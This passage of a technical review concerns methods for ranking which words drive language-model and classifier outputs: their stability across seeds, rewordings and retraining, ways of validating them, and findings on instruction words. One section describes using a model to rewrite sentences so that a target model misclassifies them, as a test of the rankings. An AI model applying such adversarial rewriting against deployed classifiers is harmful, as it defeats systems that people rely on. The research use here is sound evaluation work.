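| Method | Spearman correlation between seeds | Words shared by two top-5 lists | Seconds per review |
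|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 masked texts | 0.04 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 masked texts | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 masked texts | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 masked texts | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 |
| Shapley value sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 |

Earlier studies typically used 25, 200 or 2,000 masked texts. With 200, only about one of the top five words stayed in the top five when the seed changed. Shapley value sampling has the highest correlation, but each random order needs a model run for every word, so 25 orders take far more than 25 runs. It also shares fewer top-5 words between seeds than Kernel SHAP with 8,000 masked texts, so which method is more stable depends on the measure. Results were somewhat better on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, where Kernel SHAP with 200 masked texts reached 0.24. Stability fell as texts grew longer and was already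 much lower at 20 tokens.

These figures describe rankings within single texts. A corpus ranking can be far more stable, because random errors in different texts partly cancel. If two runs correlate at $r$ on single occurrences, and a word's true score is the same in all its texts, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory predicts the correlation between averages of $m$ occurrences:

$$r_m=\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

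If $r=0.16$ for a single occurrence, averaging over 20 occurrences raises it to 0.79, and averaging over 100 raises it to 0.95. The gain will be smaller in practice because a word's effect varies from text to text, but a ranking built from thousands of reviews can still be stable even though Kernel SHAP is unstable on a single review.

Collecting more answers also reduces the noise from random outputs, unless the pooling formula builds in a noise floor that more answers cannot lower. Rauba and colleagues checked how many answers DBSA needs by comparing GPT-3.5's word ranking with GPT-4's. The correlation between the two fluctuated when they used few answers per prompt and settled as they used more. This shows that small samples are unreliable, but the correlation can settle at a low value while each model's ranking is still noisy. Collecting a second set of answers from the same model and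 comparing the two rankings is more informative.

### Small rewordings

People would not expect correcting a typing error in a message to change its most important word. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often altering a text changes its top word. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets and made 18 altered copies of each text, one for each of six kinds of change at three levels of severity. They found the top word in each original and copy by deleting one word at a time. Two of the models they tested, BERT and RoBERTa, are encoders, which read a whole text at once and assign a label. The others are decoders, which generate text token by token, and Zhang and colleagues read the label from the probabilities of the next token.

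| Model | SST-2 (short film reviews) | AG News (news topics) | IMDB (long film reviews) | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 |
| RoBERTa | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 |

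The averages combine very different kinds of change. Deleting words gave a flip rate of 0.834 for the encoders and 0.198 for the decoders, and shuffling nearby words gave 0.692 and 0.221. Replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back, gave rates of only 0.02 to 0.03 for both groups. So most of the instability came from damaging the text rather than rewording it. The low rate for translation may mean that many texts came back from German almost unchanged. Random deletion can also remove the top word, which makes a flip certain.

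Label changes don't explain the flips, since BERT's flip rate was 0.471 even among copies that kept the original label. The top-5 lists were also steadier in the decoders, with a Jaccard index of 0.85 to 0.89, compared with 0.60 to 0.62 in the encoders. But the smallest decoder has more than 50 times as many parameters as either encoder, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and design, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

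Their rule for ties may also make the flip rate misleading. When several words have the same score, the rule picks one in a fixed way, such as taking the leftmost. If a large model's probability for the label rounds to 1 whichever word is missing, every word scores zero and the rule picks the leftmost word in every copy. The flip rate is then zero even though the method has found nothing. Restricting the comparison to texts with an unchanged label doesn't rule this out. Reporting how many texts had ties would show whether it matters.

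The choice of local score also affects stability. On 180 cases with BERT, LIME's top word changed at a rate of 0.744, compared with 0.589 for leave-one-out deletion. On tabular data, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME.

Zhang and colleagues reworded the texts, but the unstable interactions that Qin and colleagues measured suggest that the prompt template around a text can also affect the ranking. Anyone reporting a ranking from a single template should therefore name the template.

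### Retraining

Two models with the same design, training data and accuracy can still rely on different words. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models on each of several datasets, changing only the random seed. The seed set the order of the training texts, the initial weights of the final layer and which neurons training switched off at each step. They kept only models of equivalent accuracy and texts that all those models labelled alike, then correlated each model's word scores with the average scores of the other models. Their scores came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network, so perturbation scores might behave differently.

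Scores were more stable across models when specific words identified each class. When every sentence in one class contained "John" and every sentence in the other contained "James", the scores were almost identical across models. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The correlation for that class fell to about 0.7 because no word in its sentences identified it. With real texts, scores were more stable for sorting physics and mathematics abstracts, which have distinctive vocabularies, than for sorting French news articles into information and opinion.

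A correlation of 0.7 with the average of many models overstates how well any two models agree. If each model's scores are a common pattern plus independent noise, two models that correlate at $r$ will each correlate with the average at about $\sqrt r$. So a correlation of 0.7 with the average corresponds to roughly 0.5 between two models.

### An impossibility result for correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking cannot have all of the following properties when correlated inputs can change places from one trained model to another:

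- **Faithful:** if a model's score for one input is higher than its score for another, the ranking puts them in that order.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every trained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair in order, without ties.

The proof assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, which means that for any two inputs in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Suppose "terrible" and "awful" are in such a group, and a stable ranking puts "terrible" first. Because it is stable, it does so for every model, including one that scores "awful" higher, so it isn't faithful to that model. Putting "awful" first would be unfaithful to a model that scores "terrible" higher, and completeness rules out a tie.

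The argument is only four lines long, so its importance depends on how often its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must hold when the data make two inputs interchangeable and random training treats them alike. Real words are rarely that interchangeable, since "awful" also appears in "awful lot". Correlation alone does not guarantee the assumption. In a set of 32,581 loans, three pairs of variables had correlations of 0.50 to 0.86, but no pair changed order between models, because one variable in each pair clearly mattered more.

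Near-ties are common, though. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 tabular datasets. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated variables had a flip rate above 10%.

Their evidence from language models is weaker, and they call it preliminary. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews with five random seeds and scored words by the attention they received. The full rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.956, but 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring words had a flip rate above 10%. When they instead added random noise to the attention weights of ten copies, 88% of pairs were unstable and the correlation fell to 0.637. That noise was far larger than the changes made by fine-tuning, and it may have produced worse models rather than equally good ones. Attention also differs from the effect of an edit, so neither experiment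 measures how unstable a perturbation ranking is.

The theorem concerns a ranking meant to cover many trained models. Someone auditing one deployed spam filter can get a ranking that is both faithful to that filter and complete, given enough data to measure it. The conflict appears when the auditor wants the ranking to still hold after the filter is retrained, or to describe what such filters learn in general.

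For that purpose, Caraker and colleagues average each input's score over many trained models and report ties where the averages are too close to separate. If $\Delta$ is the average gap between two inputs and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, they recommend at least

$$M=\frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, rounded up. The constant is $1.645^2$, which leaves a 5% chance that the averages come out in the wrong order if they are normally distributed. A gap half as large as its standard deviation needs 11 models. On German credit data, averaging 25 models reduced one pair's flip rate from 40% to zero, but a pair of nearly identical bill amounts in Taiwanese data still flipped 16% of the time.

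### Comparing different models

Rauba and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between the DBSA rankings of seven language models. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is only 0.14, the median of the 21 pairs, though they give these two as an example of similar architectures when they describe some models as better aligned with each other. This is GPT-4's highest correlation with any model, but GPT-3.5 has a correlation of 0.38 with Mistral-7B. The highest correlation in the table is 0.44, between Mistral-7B and MagicPrompt, a model that writes prompts for an image generator.

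Sampling error could easily account for the correlation of 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Rauba and colleagues used a prompt describing a patient with heart failure in the comparison just before this one. If the table comes from the same prompt, each correlation is based on about 57 different words and punctuation marks. The standard error for two unrelated rankings of that length is $1/\sqrt{56}=0.13$, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.26 to differ significantly from zero. The approximate 95% interval for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is −0.13 to 0.39. A Bonferroni correction for 21 pairs raises the threshold to about 0.41, and the only two pairs that exceed it both include MagicPrompt.

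If every model receives the same replacements, words without close synonyms will tend to score high in all of them. This produces a positive correlation between the models' scores, so even a significant correlation would not show that two models process the text alike.

Low correlations are just as hard to interpret, because noise in either ranking pulls them towards zero. If each model's ranking correlated with its own repeat at only 0.40, two models with identical true rankings would also correlate at only about 0.40. Running each model twice would measure this limit. Without those repeat runs, we can't tell from the table whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 depend on different words or whether 40 answers per prompt were too few.

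### How many occurrences a comparison needs

Suppose editing one word changes the output by 0.10 on average and editing another changes it by 0.08. The local scores of each have a standard deviation of 0.3. With $n$ independent occurrences of each word, the standard error of the difference between the averages is $0.3\sqrt{2/n}$. For the true difference to equal 1.96 standard errors,

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times2\times0.3^2}{0.02^2}\approx1{,}730$$

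With 1,730 occurrences of each word, the observed difference will fall below the threshold half the time. Detecting the difference in 80% of studies takes about 3,530 occurrences of each word. A word such as "table" typically appears about 200 times per million words, so even 1,730 occurrences require a corpus of almost nine million words. If the averages were 0.10 and 0.05, about 280 occurrences would be enough. Most corpora are therefore large enough to separate strong words from weak ones, but not the word ranked 14th from the word ranked 15th.

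More model calls per occurrence reduce only part of the variance. The variance of 0.09 might consist of 0.06 from real differences between texts and 0.03 from random edits and outputs. Averaging ten trials per occurrence would then reduce the total to 0.063 and the number of occurrences needed to about 1,210. Even unlimited trials would only reduce that number to about 1,150. After a few trials per occurrence, it is better to use further model calls on new texts.

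Occurrences in the same text are not independent, which further raises the number needed. If a word occurs three times in each text and the local scores within a text correlate at 0.4, the variance of the average grows by a factor of $1+(3-1)\times0.4=1.8$, so the number of occurrences needed rises from 1,730 to about 3,110.

### Making comparisons fairer

Using the same texts and random seeds for both words can reduce the number of items needed. This is always possible in a fixed prompt, because every test item contains every word. If the scores of two words correlate at 0.5 across items, the standard deviation of their difference is 0.3 instead of 0.42, and 865 items are enough instead of 1,730. Using one set of unedited answers for all the words also helps, because an unusual set shifts every signed score by the same amount. The shift cancels when the researcher compares words, but not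 in a test of whether a word has any effect. In a corpus, pairing works only for words that occur in the same texts, but the researcher can still give all words the same number of trials and the same kinds of edit.

To measure how far the ranking depends on the choice of texts, the researcher can use a bootstrap:

1. Store the local score of every occurrence, with a label for its text.
2. Draw as many texts as the corpus contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
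3. Pool the stored scores of the drawn texts and rank the words.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and record each word's range of ranks.

Resampling needs no new model calls. Drawing whole texts rather than single occurrences keeps related occurrences together, so the ranges are not too narrow. If the same people wrote many of the texts, the researcher should resample by author instead. The ranges don't show how much the ranking would change after retraining or rewording, and measuring that requires new runs.

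A word found in only one text will be missing from about 37% of the bootstrap draws and have the same average in all the others, so the bootstrap would make it look perfectly stable. Requiring each word to appear in a minimum number of texts prevents this. Shrinkage also reduces the swings in rare words' averages, but it doesn't add information about those words.

### Rank intervals and tied groups

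A numbered list implies more precision than most corpora can provide. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, give each feature a range of possible ranks instead. They test every pair of features and collect the differences that hold up after a correction for the number of tests. Let $D$ be the set of pairs $(k,j)$ for which the test places $k$ above $j$. With $p$ features, the highest and lowest plausible ranks of feature $j$ are

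$$L_j=1+\#\{k:(k,j)\in D\},\qquad U_j=p-\#\{k:(j,k)\in D\}$$

Suppose the tests place "refund" above "free", "offer" and "winner", and all four above "the", but find no clear order among the middle three. Then "refund" has rank 1, "the" has rank 5, and the other three each have a range from 2 to 4. The researcher can report those three as a tied group. If the chance of any false ordering in $D$ is at most 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every range contains its word's true rank.

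Their method needs a score for every feature in every observation and compares features with paired tests. This suits a fixed prompt, whose words are the same in every observation. In a corpus, most words are missing from most texts, so the researcher would need tests that account for words appearing in different texts and more than once in the same text.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of features, so correcting for them makes real differences much harder to detect. For a vocabulary of 5,000 words there are about 12.5 million pairs, and a Bonferroni correction raises the required difference from 1.96 standard errors to about 5.9, which takes nine times as many occurrences as without the correction. For 20 words there are 190 pairs, the threshold is about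 3.65 standard errors, and three and a half times as many occurrences are needed. The smaller correction is another reason to choose the candidates on one set of texts and score them on another. Goldwasser and Hooker concentrate on verifying the highest ranks, which is often all that a reader of the list needs.

### Stable rankings can be wrong

A stable ranking doesn't necessarily measure how important words are to the model. An alphabetical list of the vocabulary, for example, is stable but has nothing to do with the model. In practice, a ranking can stay much the same in every run because summed scores favour common words, or because deletions mainly test a classifier's reaction to bad grammar. Using more texts and trials makes such rankings more stable without making them more accurate.

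Some techniques make the scores more stable but less accurate. Hwang and colleagues found that condensing SHAP's background data into a few typical rows made repeat runs agree more closely, but the scores could differ sharply from those based on all the data. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that a model's explanations can be "stably misleading".

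## Testing whether the ranking is right

A ranking from natural text can't be checked against a known correct ranking, because nobody has a list of the words a language model depends on. Annotators can't supply one, because they know what a text means but not how a particular model processes it. There can also be more than one correct ranking, since a word's score depends on what replaces it.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists several substitutes for the ground truth that earlier studies had used, including human reasoning, gradients and changes in predicted probability. These substitutes led to conflicting advice about which method to use. A researcher can instead build cases where the right answer is known, or test a prediction that follows from the ranking.

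### Prompts with an obvious key word

Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested ZIP, their mixture of substitutions and deletions, on 20 prompts in which one word plainly decides the answer, such as "Say the word green". ZIP found the key word in 90% of the prompts and LIME in 60%.

Twenty prompts is a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals run from 68% to 99% for ZIP and from 36% to 81% for LIME, so they overlap. Both methods worked on the same prompts, so it is more informative to look at the prompts where one succeeded and the other failed. ZIP succeeded on 18 and LIME on 12, which leaves three possibilities:

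| ZIP's two misses that LIME found | Only ZIP succeeded | Only LIME succeeded | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| One | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Both | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |

ZIP is probably better on prompts like these, but the evidence is not strong. The test is also easy, because "green" is clearly the most important word in "Say the word green" and almost any change to that word changes the answer. A method that fails this test has a serious problem, but one that passes may still do badly on a long prompt in which a dozen words each matter a little.

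### Planted words

Bastings and colleagues altered the training data so that they would know what a classifier relied on. They invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original texts, inserted them at random places in copies of real texts, and labelled each copy according to one of three rules:

- **One word:** one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Word in context:** these tokens decide the label only when a third token is also present.
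- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For rules involving more than one token, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a token on its own would not be an unfamiliar input.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained planted tokens, the classifiers trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Those trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The rest of the text therefore did not help predict these labels, so the planted tokens should come first in any correct ranking.

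The main measure was precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted. With two planted tokens, a precision of 0.50 means that, on average, a method put one of them in the top two. The table gives some results for BERT and a bidirectional LSTM on long film reviews.

| Method | Classifier | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
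| Size of the gradient | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

A method that works on one classifier can fail on another, and success with one planted word doesn't guarantee success with two. Small technical choices also mattered. For example, averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of measuring its overall size cut the precision for one word from 0.99 to about 0.4. Each result comes from a single training run, and both networks are tiny by 2026 standards, so the protocol is more useful today than the scores.

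Bastings and colleagues tested three kinds of gradient method and LIME, but not leave-one-out deletion. Deletion would need extra care because the planted label is random, so in a balanced dataset it agrees with the review's own sentiment about half the time. If a favourable review contains the token for "positive", deleting the token still leaves a favourable review. The prediction may hardly change, and the token will then look unimportant even though the classifier relies on it. The researcher can avoid this by planting tokens that contradict the text. Bastings and colleagues also tried a test set of this kind and got very similar results for their methods, but such a set could greatly change the results for deletion.

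The protocol is used to judge rankings within single texts, but it could also test how scores are pooled across texts. A researcher could plant three words that follow the same rule, one in 10 texts, one in 100 and one in 1,000, along with a fourth word that appears in 1,000 texts with random labels. The first three words should score about equally if scores are averaged and rank by frequency if they are summed. With either method, the fourth word should score far below the others.

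A customer usually can't retrain a closed generative model in this way, but can write the rule into the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer "no" whenever a message contains "marmalade". If the model follows the rule, "marmalade" should rank first among the words in the messages. However, a model may respond much more strongly to a word mentioned in its instructions than to one it learned to use in training. Planted words in general have this weakness, because they determine the answer, while most real words only make it somewhat more likely.

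### Templates

CheckList, a test kit for language software, generates sentences from templates and specifies how a classifier should respond when one part changes. In an invariance test, the label should stay the same, for example when "Alicia" becomes "Haley" in a tweet thanking an airline. In a directional test, the classifier's confidence should move in a specified direction, for example when someone adds "You are exceptional" to a tweet.

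Pandey and colleagues used these expectations to check SMAB, their bandit method for scoring words by label flips. They took about 35,000 sentences from 38 types of test and scored 8,498 words. Most words from invariance templates scored below 0.2. Words from directional templates scored higher on average, though they ranged from 0 to 1. "Newark" scored 0.04 and "Jeremy" 0.09, while "exceptional" scored 0.62 and "creepy" 0.76.

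One exception was a random user name, "@MZ0ql9", which scored 0.93 although it came from an invariance template. The name came at the end of a complaint about a wasted taxi fare. The classifier may wrongly react to meaningless names. But the template only requires the label to stay the same when one user name replaces another, while SMAB replaces the name with any word that a masked language model rates as likely. If the replacement was "Thanks" or "Terrible", the label could reasonably change. Checking the replacements would show which explanation is right.

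This problem affects the whole comparison, because the ranking expected from a template holds only for the edits its designer had in mind. Pandey and colleagues also acknowledge that templates only approximate a word's true score, because that score depends on the classifier. A biased classifier might react strongly to "Jeremy", and a correct ranking would then not match the template.

Another test of SMAB measured how many high-scoring words could change a label when replaced. In a test set of 1,800 examples, 104 words scored above 0.9, and replacing the word flipped a label for about 83 of them, or 80%. The proportion rose with the score when SMAB used Thompson sampling, so the scores carry some information. But the test uses the same kind of replacement as the scoring, so it mainly shows that the flips recur in other sentences. A word also passes if replacing it flips the label of just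 one sentence, which favours common words in both the test and the scores.

### Added instructions

Hackmann and colleagues tested their underscore method by adding an instruction to the end of a system prompt. They measured how much the whole instruction changed the model's answers, then masked its words one at a time to score each word, and took the highest score. If the scores are sound, instructions with large effects should contain words with high scores.

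| System prompt | Added instruction | Score for the answers |
|---|---|---|
| A role, such as "You are a surgeon" | Give a detailed answer | Word count |
| A role | Prefer technical terms | Reading ease |
| A role | Focus on how [COMPANY] could help | Similarity to the company's name |
| Answer truthfully | Respond in the form of a long story | Word count |
| Answer truthfully | Explain the answer like I am five | Reading ease |
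| Answer truthfully | Describe if there are any relationships to AI research | Similarity to "AI" |

They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and scored every answer on all three measures. The correlation between the instruction's effect and its highest word score was positive for every combination of model and measure, although they had too few results from Llama 2 to be confident about that model.

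A positive correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because noise alone can produce one. Both quantities are measured against the answers to the full prompt, so if those answers happen to be unusually long, the instruction and each of its words will all appear to have a large effect. Even if neither the instruction nor its words have any effect, the absolute differences will correlate at about 0.22 for a single word, assuming that the noise is normal and equally large everywhere and that both calculations use the same answers to the full prompt. The correlation will be higher still for the largest difference among several words. Differences in variability between prompts also raise it, because prompts with more variable answers tend to have higher values on both measures.

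*PromptExp* (2024) describes a version of the test with a control. It adds "Give a short answer" to a prompt and correlates the change in the answer's length with the highest importance score among the added words. It then does the same with the highest score in the rest of the prompt, which serves as the control. Noise should raise both correlations, so the scores pass only if the correlation is clearly higher for the added words.

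Hackmann and colleagues found that the highest word score was usually larger than the effect of the whole instruction. They had expected this, because one word may lengthen the answers while another shortens them. Noise probably contributes too, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

The exception was "Respond in the form of a long story", given to GPT-3.5 Turbo and scored by word count. The whole instruction usually had a larger effect than any of its words. Hackmann and colleagues suggest that "long" and "story" both lengthen the answer, which fits this result. They also suggest that the model needs the full instruction for this to work, but then masking either word would remove the whole effect, and each word would score as high as the instruction. The result fits better if each word adds some length on its own, or if one can partly substitute for the other.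 Masking the two words together would help settle the question.

This design also checks only the highest-scoring word in each instruction, so it would not detect errors in the order of the other words.

### Removing the highest-ranked words

For natural text, the usual test is to delete words in order of rank and see how fast the model's confidence falls. A good ranking should produce a large fall early on. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) turns this into one number. Mor and colleagues adapted it to a corpus-level list of $k$ words for class $c$:

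$$\mathrm{AOPC}^k=\frac{1}{k+1}\cdot\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{d\in S_c}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[p(c\mid d)-p(c\mid d^{[i]})\right]$$

where $S_c$ is the set of texts that the classifier assigns to class $c$, $p$ is the probability it gives to that class, and $d^{[i]}$ is text $d$ without any occurrence of the top $i$ words. A text that contains none of the words contributes zero.

Suppose a text starts at a probability of 0.90, and deleting three words in turn lowers it to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. The drops from the starting point are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45, so the AOPC is $1.15/4=0.29$. If another ranking deletes the same words in a different order and the probabilities are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.45, the AOPC is $0.65/4=0.16$. Both rankings end at the same probability, but the first has a higher AOPC because it places the influential words earlier.

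Mor and colleagues ran this test on four sets of tweets and product reviews, using lists of up to 20 words and five random seeds. Their probabilistic score consistently produced the steepest early rise. The square root and the entropy-based score did about as well overall, and the plain average did worst. They found the same pattern with DeBERTa, BERT and logistic regression classifiers.

The average does poorly partly because AOPC averages the drops in probability over every text in the class, including those that don't contain the deleted word. If deleting "refund" lowers the probability by 0.60 but only 2% of texts contain the word, its average drop is 0.012. If deleting "not" lowers it by 0.05 but 40% of texts contain it, its average drop is 0.020. AOPC is therefore a suitable test for a ranking of words by their effect on the classifier across the whole corpus, but a poor one for a ranking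 by how strongly words affect it when they occur.

The probabilistic score also beat a baseline that needs no edits to the texts. This baseline scores each word by the share of texts containing it that the classifier assigns to the class. A word that appears in only one text therefore gets a perfect score if the classifier assigns that text to the class. The baseline's top 20 can fill up with such rare words, and deleting them would change very little. A baseline that left out rare words would be harder to beat.

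### Why removal tests are circular

A deletion test favors rankings made by deletion. For a list of one word, the AOPC is half the average drop from deleting that word everywhere. If a researcher ranked the words by their total drop from the same deletions in the same texts, the top word must have the highest AOPC of any one-word list, whatever caused the drop.

The test also has the same problem with off-distribution inputs as the scoring method. If words rank highly only because the grammar requires them, as with Harbecke and Alt's imaginary classifier, deleting them sharply lowers the classifier's confidence, and the test appears to confirm the ranking. Fel and colleagues also tested their rankings by deleting words, which may partly explain why leave-one-out deletion scored better than gradient methods.

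Mor and colleagues' results are less circular, because they found anchors by replacing the surrounding words and then tested the list by deletion. Other researchers can also rank words with one kind of edit and test them with another, on fresh texts. If a list made by deletion also does well when a masked language model supplies replacements, bad grammar is unlikely to be the main cause of the ranking. Repeating the deletion test on fresh texts wouldn't show this, because deletion damages their grammar too.

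### Retraining after removal

Another test is to delete the highest-ranked words from both the training and test texts, train a new model, and measure how far its accuracy falls. The new model has learned from texts with missing words, so a loss of accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information.

But this tests what the data contain, which can differ from what the original model used. Suppose "terrible" and "awful" nearly always occur together and the original model relied only on "terrible". A new model trained without "terrible" can learn to use "awful" and be just as accurate. A correct ranking would then fail the test. Two variables in Breiman's diabetes data overlapped in the same way.

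If the researcher deletes one list of words from positive texts and another from negative texts, the new model may learn to identify a text's label from which list is missing. Accuracy could then stay high even if both lists contain the words that mattered most. Deleting the same list from every text reduces this risk.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because the researcher has to train a new model for each ranking, and preferably several to average out the effect of the random seed. Hase and colleagues train on randomly shortened texts, which takes less computation because they can use one retrained model to test many rankings.

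### Adding words instead

Mor and colleagues also tested their lists by adding text instead of deleting it. They wrote short sentences around words from the top ten for a class and added each sentence to every text with the opposite label. They then replaced the listed word in the added sentence with another word, or left it out, and compared the drops in accuracy.

| Added sentence | Fall with the listed word | Fall with the alternative |
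|---|---|---|
| I was a bit **disappointed** / unsatisfied with this game's performance | 32% | 2% |
| It is just a **small** / usual item | 60% | 8% |
| This store contained **classic** / board games | 52% | 0% |
| People should **support** / back others more | 62% | 1% |
| People shouldn't fret over this **crisis** / situation | 62% | 2% |

Across all eight sentences, the average fall was about 52% with the listed word and 3.5% without it. This is good evidence that the classifiers react to these particular words. "Disappointed" and "unsatisfied" mean nearly the same thing in the first sentence, yet only "disappointed" had a large effect. The added sentences are also grammatical, so ungrammatical text can't explain the result.

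The test is weaker evidence about the ranking as a whole. Mor and colleagues wrote the eight sentences by hand and chose the alternatives themselves, so other choices might have narrowed the gap. They didn't compare the top ten with words further down the list. A word that changes the label when added also nearly meets the definition of an anchor, which is enough to secure a label by itself. A ranking made by leave-one-out deletion could therefore be correct and still do worse on this test.

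Pandey and colleagues tried a more practical test, in which a language model rewrites film-review sentences so that the same model will misclassify them. Three of their instructions are general, such as replacing up to two words with synonyms. Another three name the two words in the sentence with the highest SMAB scores. The table shows how often the model misclassified the rewritten sentence.

| Model attacked | Best general instruction | Instructions naming high-scoring words |
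|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 37.3% to 52.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.2% | 30.6% to 61.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.7% | 28.4% to 37.2% |

Naming the words clearly helped against GPT-3.5. Against the other two models, naming them raised the best result only slightly, and some of the instructions did much worse. (For Qwen, Pandey and colleagues give 28.8% as the best result from a general instruction, but their table has 36.7% for synonyms.) No instruction named two random words, so the gain against GPT-3.5 could come from naming specific words rather than the right ones.

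### Comparison with people

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also compared their scores with the judgement of 15 participants, who agreed with each other only moderately, with a Jaccard index of 0.47. At that index, two people who choose the same number of words share about 64% of their choices. If two people each picked three words at random from a ten-word prompt, the expected index would be 0.20. The participants' choices are therefore far from arbitrary, but no ranking could closely match all 15 of them.

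The scores of closed models matched people's choices better than open models' scores did. This could be because closed models process prompts more as people do, or because the open models' scores were noisier. Repeat runs of each model would show how noisy its scores are.

Agreement with people shows that a ranking is plausible, but an auditor needs it to be faithful to the model. For example, a classifier might ignore the wording of a film review whenever it finds a rating such as "3 out of 10". People asked to pick the important words would probably choose "boring" and "terrible". A correct ranking would put the rating first and score poorly against their choices, while a ranking that put those words first would score well despite being wrong about the classifier. Comparison with people is therefore least reliable when a model has learned something nobody expected, which is often what the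 auditor is trying to find.

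## What such rankings have shown about language models

Most published rankings describe models that are now old. The findings about instruction words come from chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and those about names, spam and hate speech come mainly from older classifiers. But the study that compares models' stated reasons with measured effects used models from 2026.

### Instruction words

Gohari Sadr and colleagues used ZIP to score the words of seven prompts on GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They paired five of the prompts with algebra questions (AQUA-RAT), easier arithmetic (GSM8K) and common-sense questions from the BIG-bench collection. The other two prompts were for translation. The table shows the highest-scoring word in "Let's think step-by-step" among the words that passed ZIP's significance test.

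| Model | AQUA-RAT | GSM8K | BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | step-by-step | step-by-step | think |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | step-by-step | step-by-step | step-by-step |
| Mixtral | Let's | none | Let's |
| Llama 2 | Let's | none | think |

The top-ranked word therefore depends on both the model and the task, though some margins are tiny. On BIG-bench, Mixtral's scores were 58.60 for "Let's" and 58.50 for "step-by-step".

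Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that "step-by-step" is consistently important for mathematics. For GPT-4o mini, this is only partly true. Four of the prompts contain the phrase, and each was used with both sets of mathematics questions. "Step-by-step" ranked highest in five of these eight cases, "answer" in two and "plan" in one. The researchers also suggest that closed models respond to fewer words than open ones. This fits the BIG-bench results for "Let's think step-by-step", where each closed model had one significant word and the open models had two or three. But on GSM8K, each closed model had one significant word and the open models had none.

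In the translation prompts, "translation" and "refine" scored highest on GPT-4o mini. Editing "translation" changed the BLEU score by an average of 0.11 for German and 0.07 for Chinese.

A high score doesn't mean a word helps. In the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", "step-by-step" had the highest score for GPT-4o mini on AQUA-RAT, 34.49. Yet deleting it corrected the model's answer to a question about the cost of "4 dozen apples and bananas". The model had assumed 24 of each fruit, but after the deletion it priced four dozen of each, as the question's author intended.

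Nouns made up 47.4% to 65.9% of the significant words, depending on the model. That range means little without the share of nouns in the prompts. By a rough count, nouns are about 44% of the content words in the seven prompts if "step-by-step" counts as a noun, and about 33% if it doesn't. Nouns may still matter more than other words, but the lower end of the range is close to what random selection from the content words would give.

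### Do prompts matter more on hard tasks?

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also report that ZIP scores fall as accuracy rises, with correlations stronger than −0.9 for every prompt they checked. They conclude that a prompt's wording has more effect on difficult tasks. Each correlation covers one model and only three datasets. With three points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would correlate more strongly than 0.9 in either direction about 29% of the time. Two of the five correlations are not significant at the 0.05 level, and all five use the same three datasets, so they aren't independent evidence.

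The pattern could also arise because the models answer hard questions less consistently, since ZIP scores include random variation and the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.5. The last column below shows the percentage of answers that could differ between two runs of the same prompt. The calculation assumes that GPT-4o mini has the same chance of being right on every question in a dataset, answers independently each time, and always makes the same mistake when wrong.

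| Dataset | Accuracy | Highest ZIP score | Disagreement with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT | 68.26% | 28.44 | 43 |
| GSM8K | 91.59% | 5.83 | 15 |
| BIG-bench | 96.93% | 3.80 | 6 |

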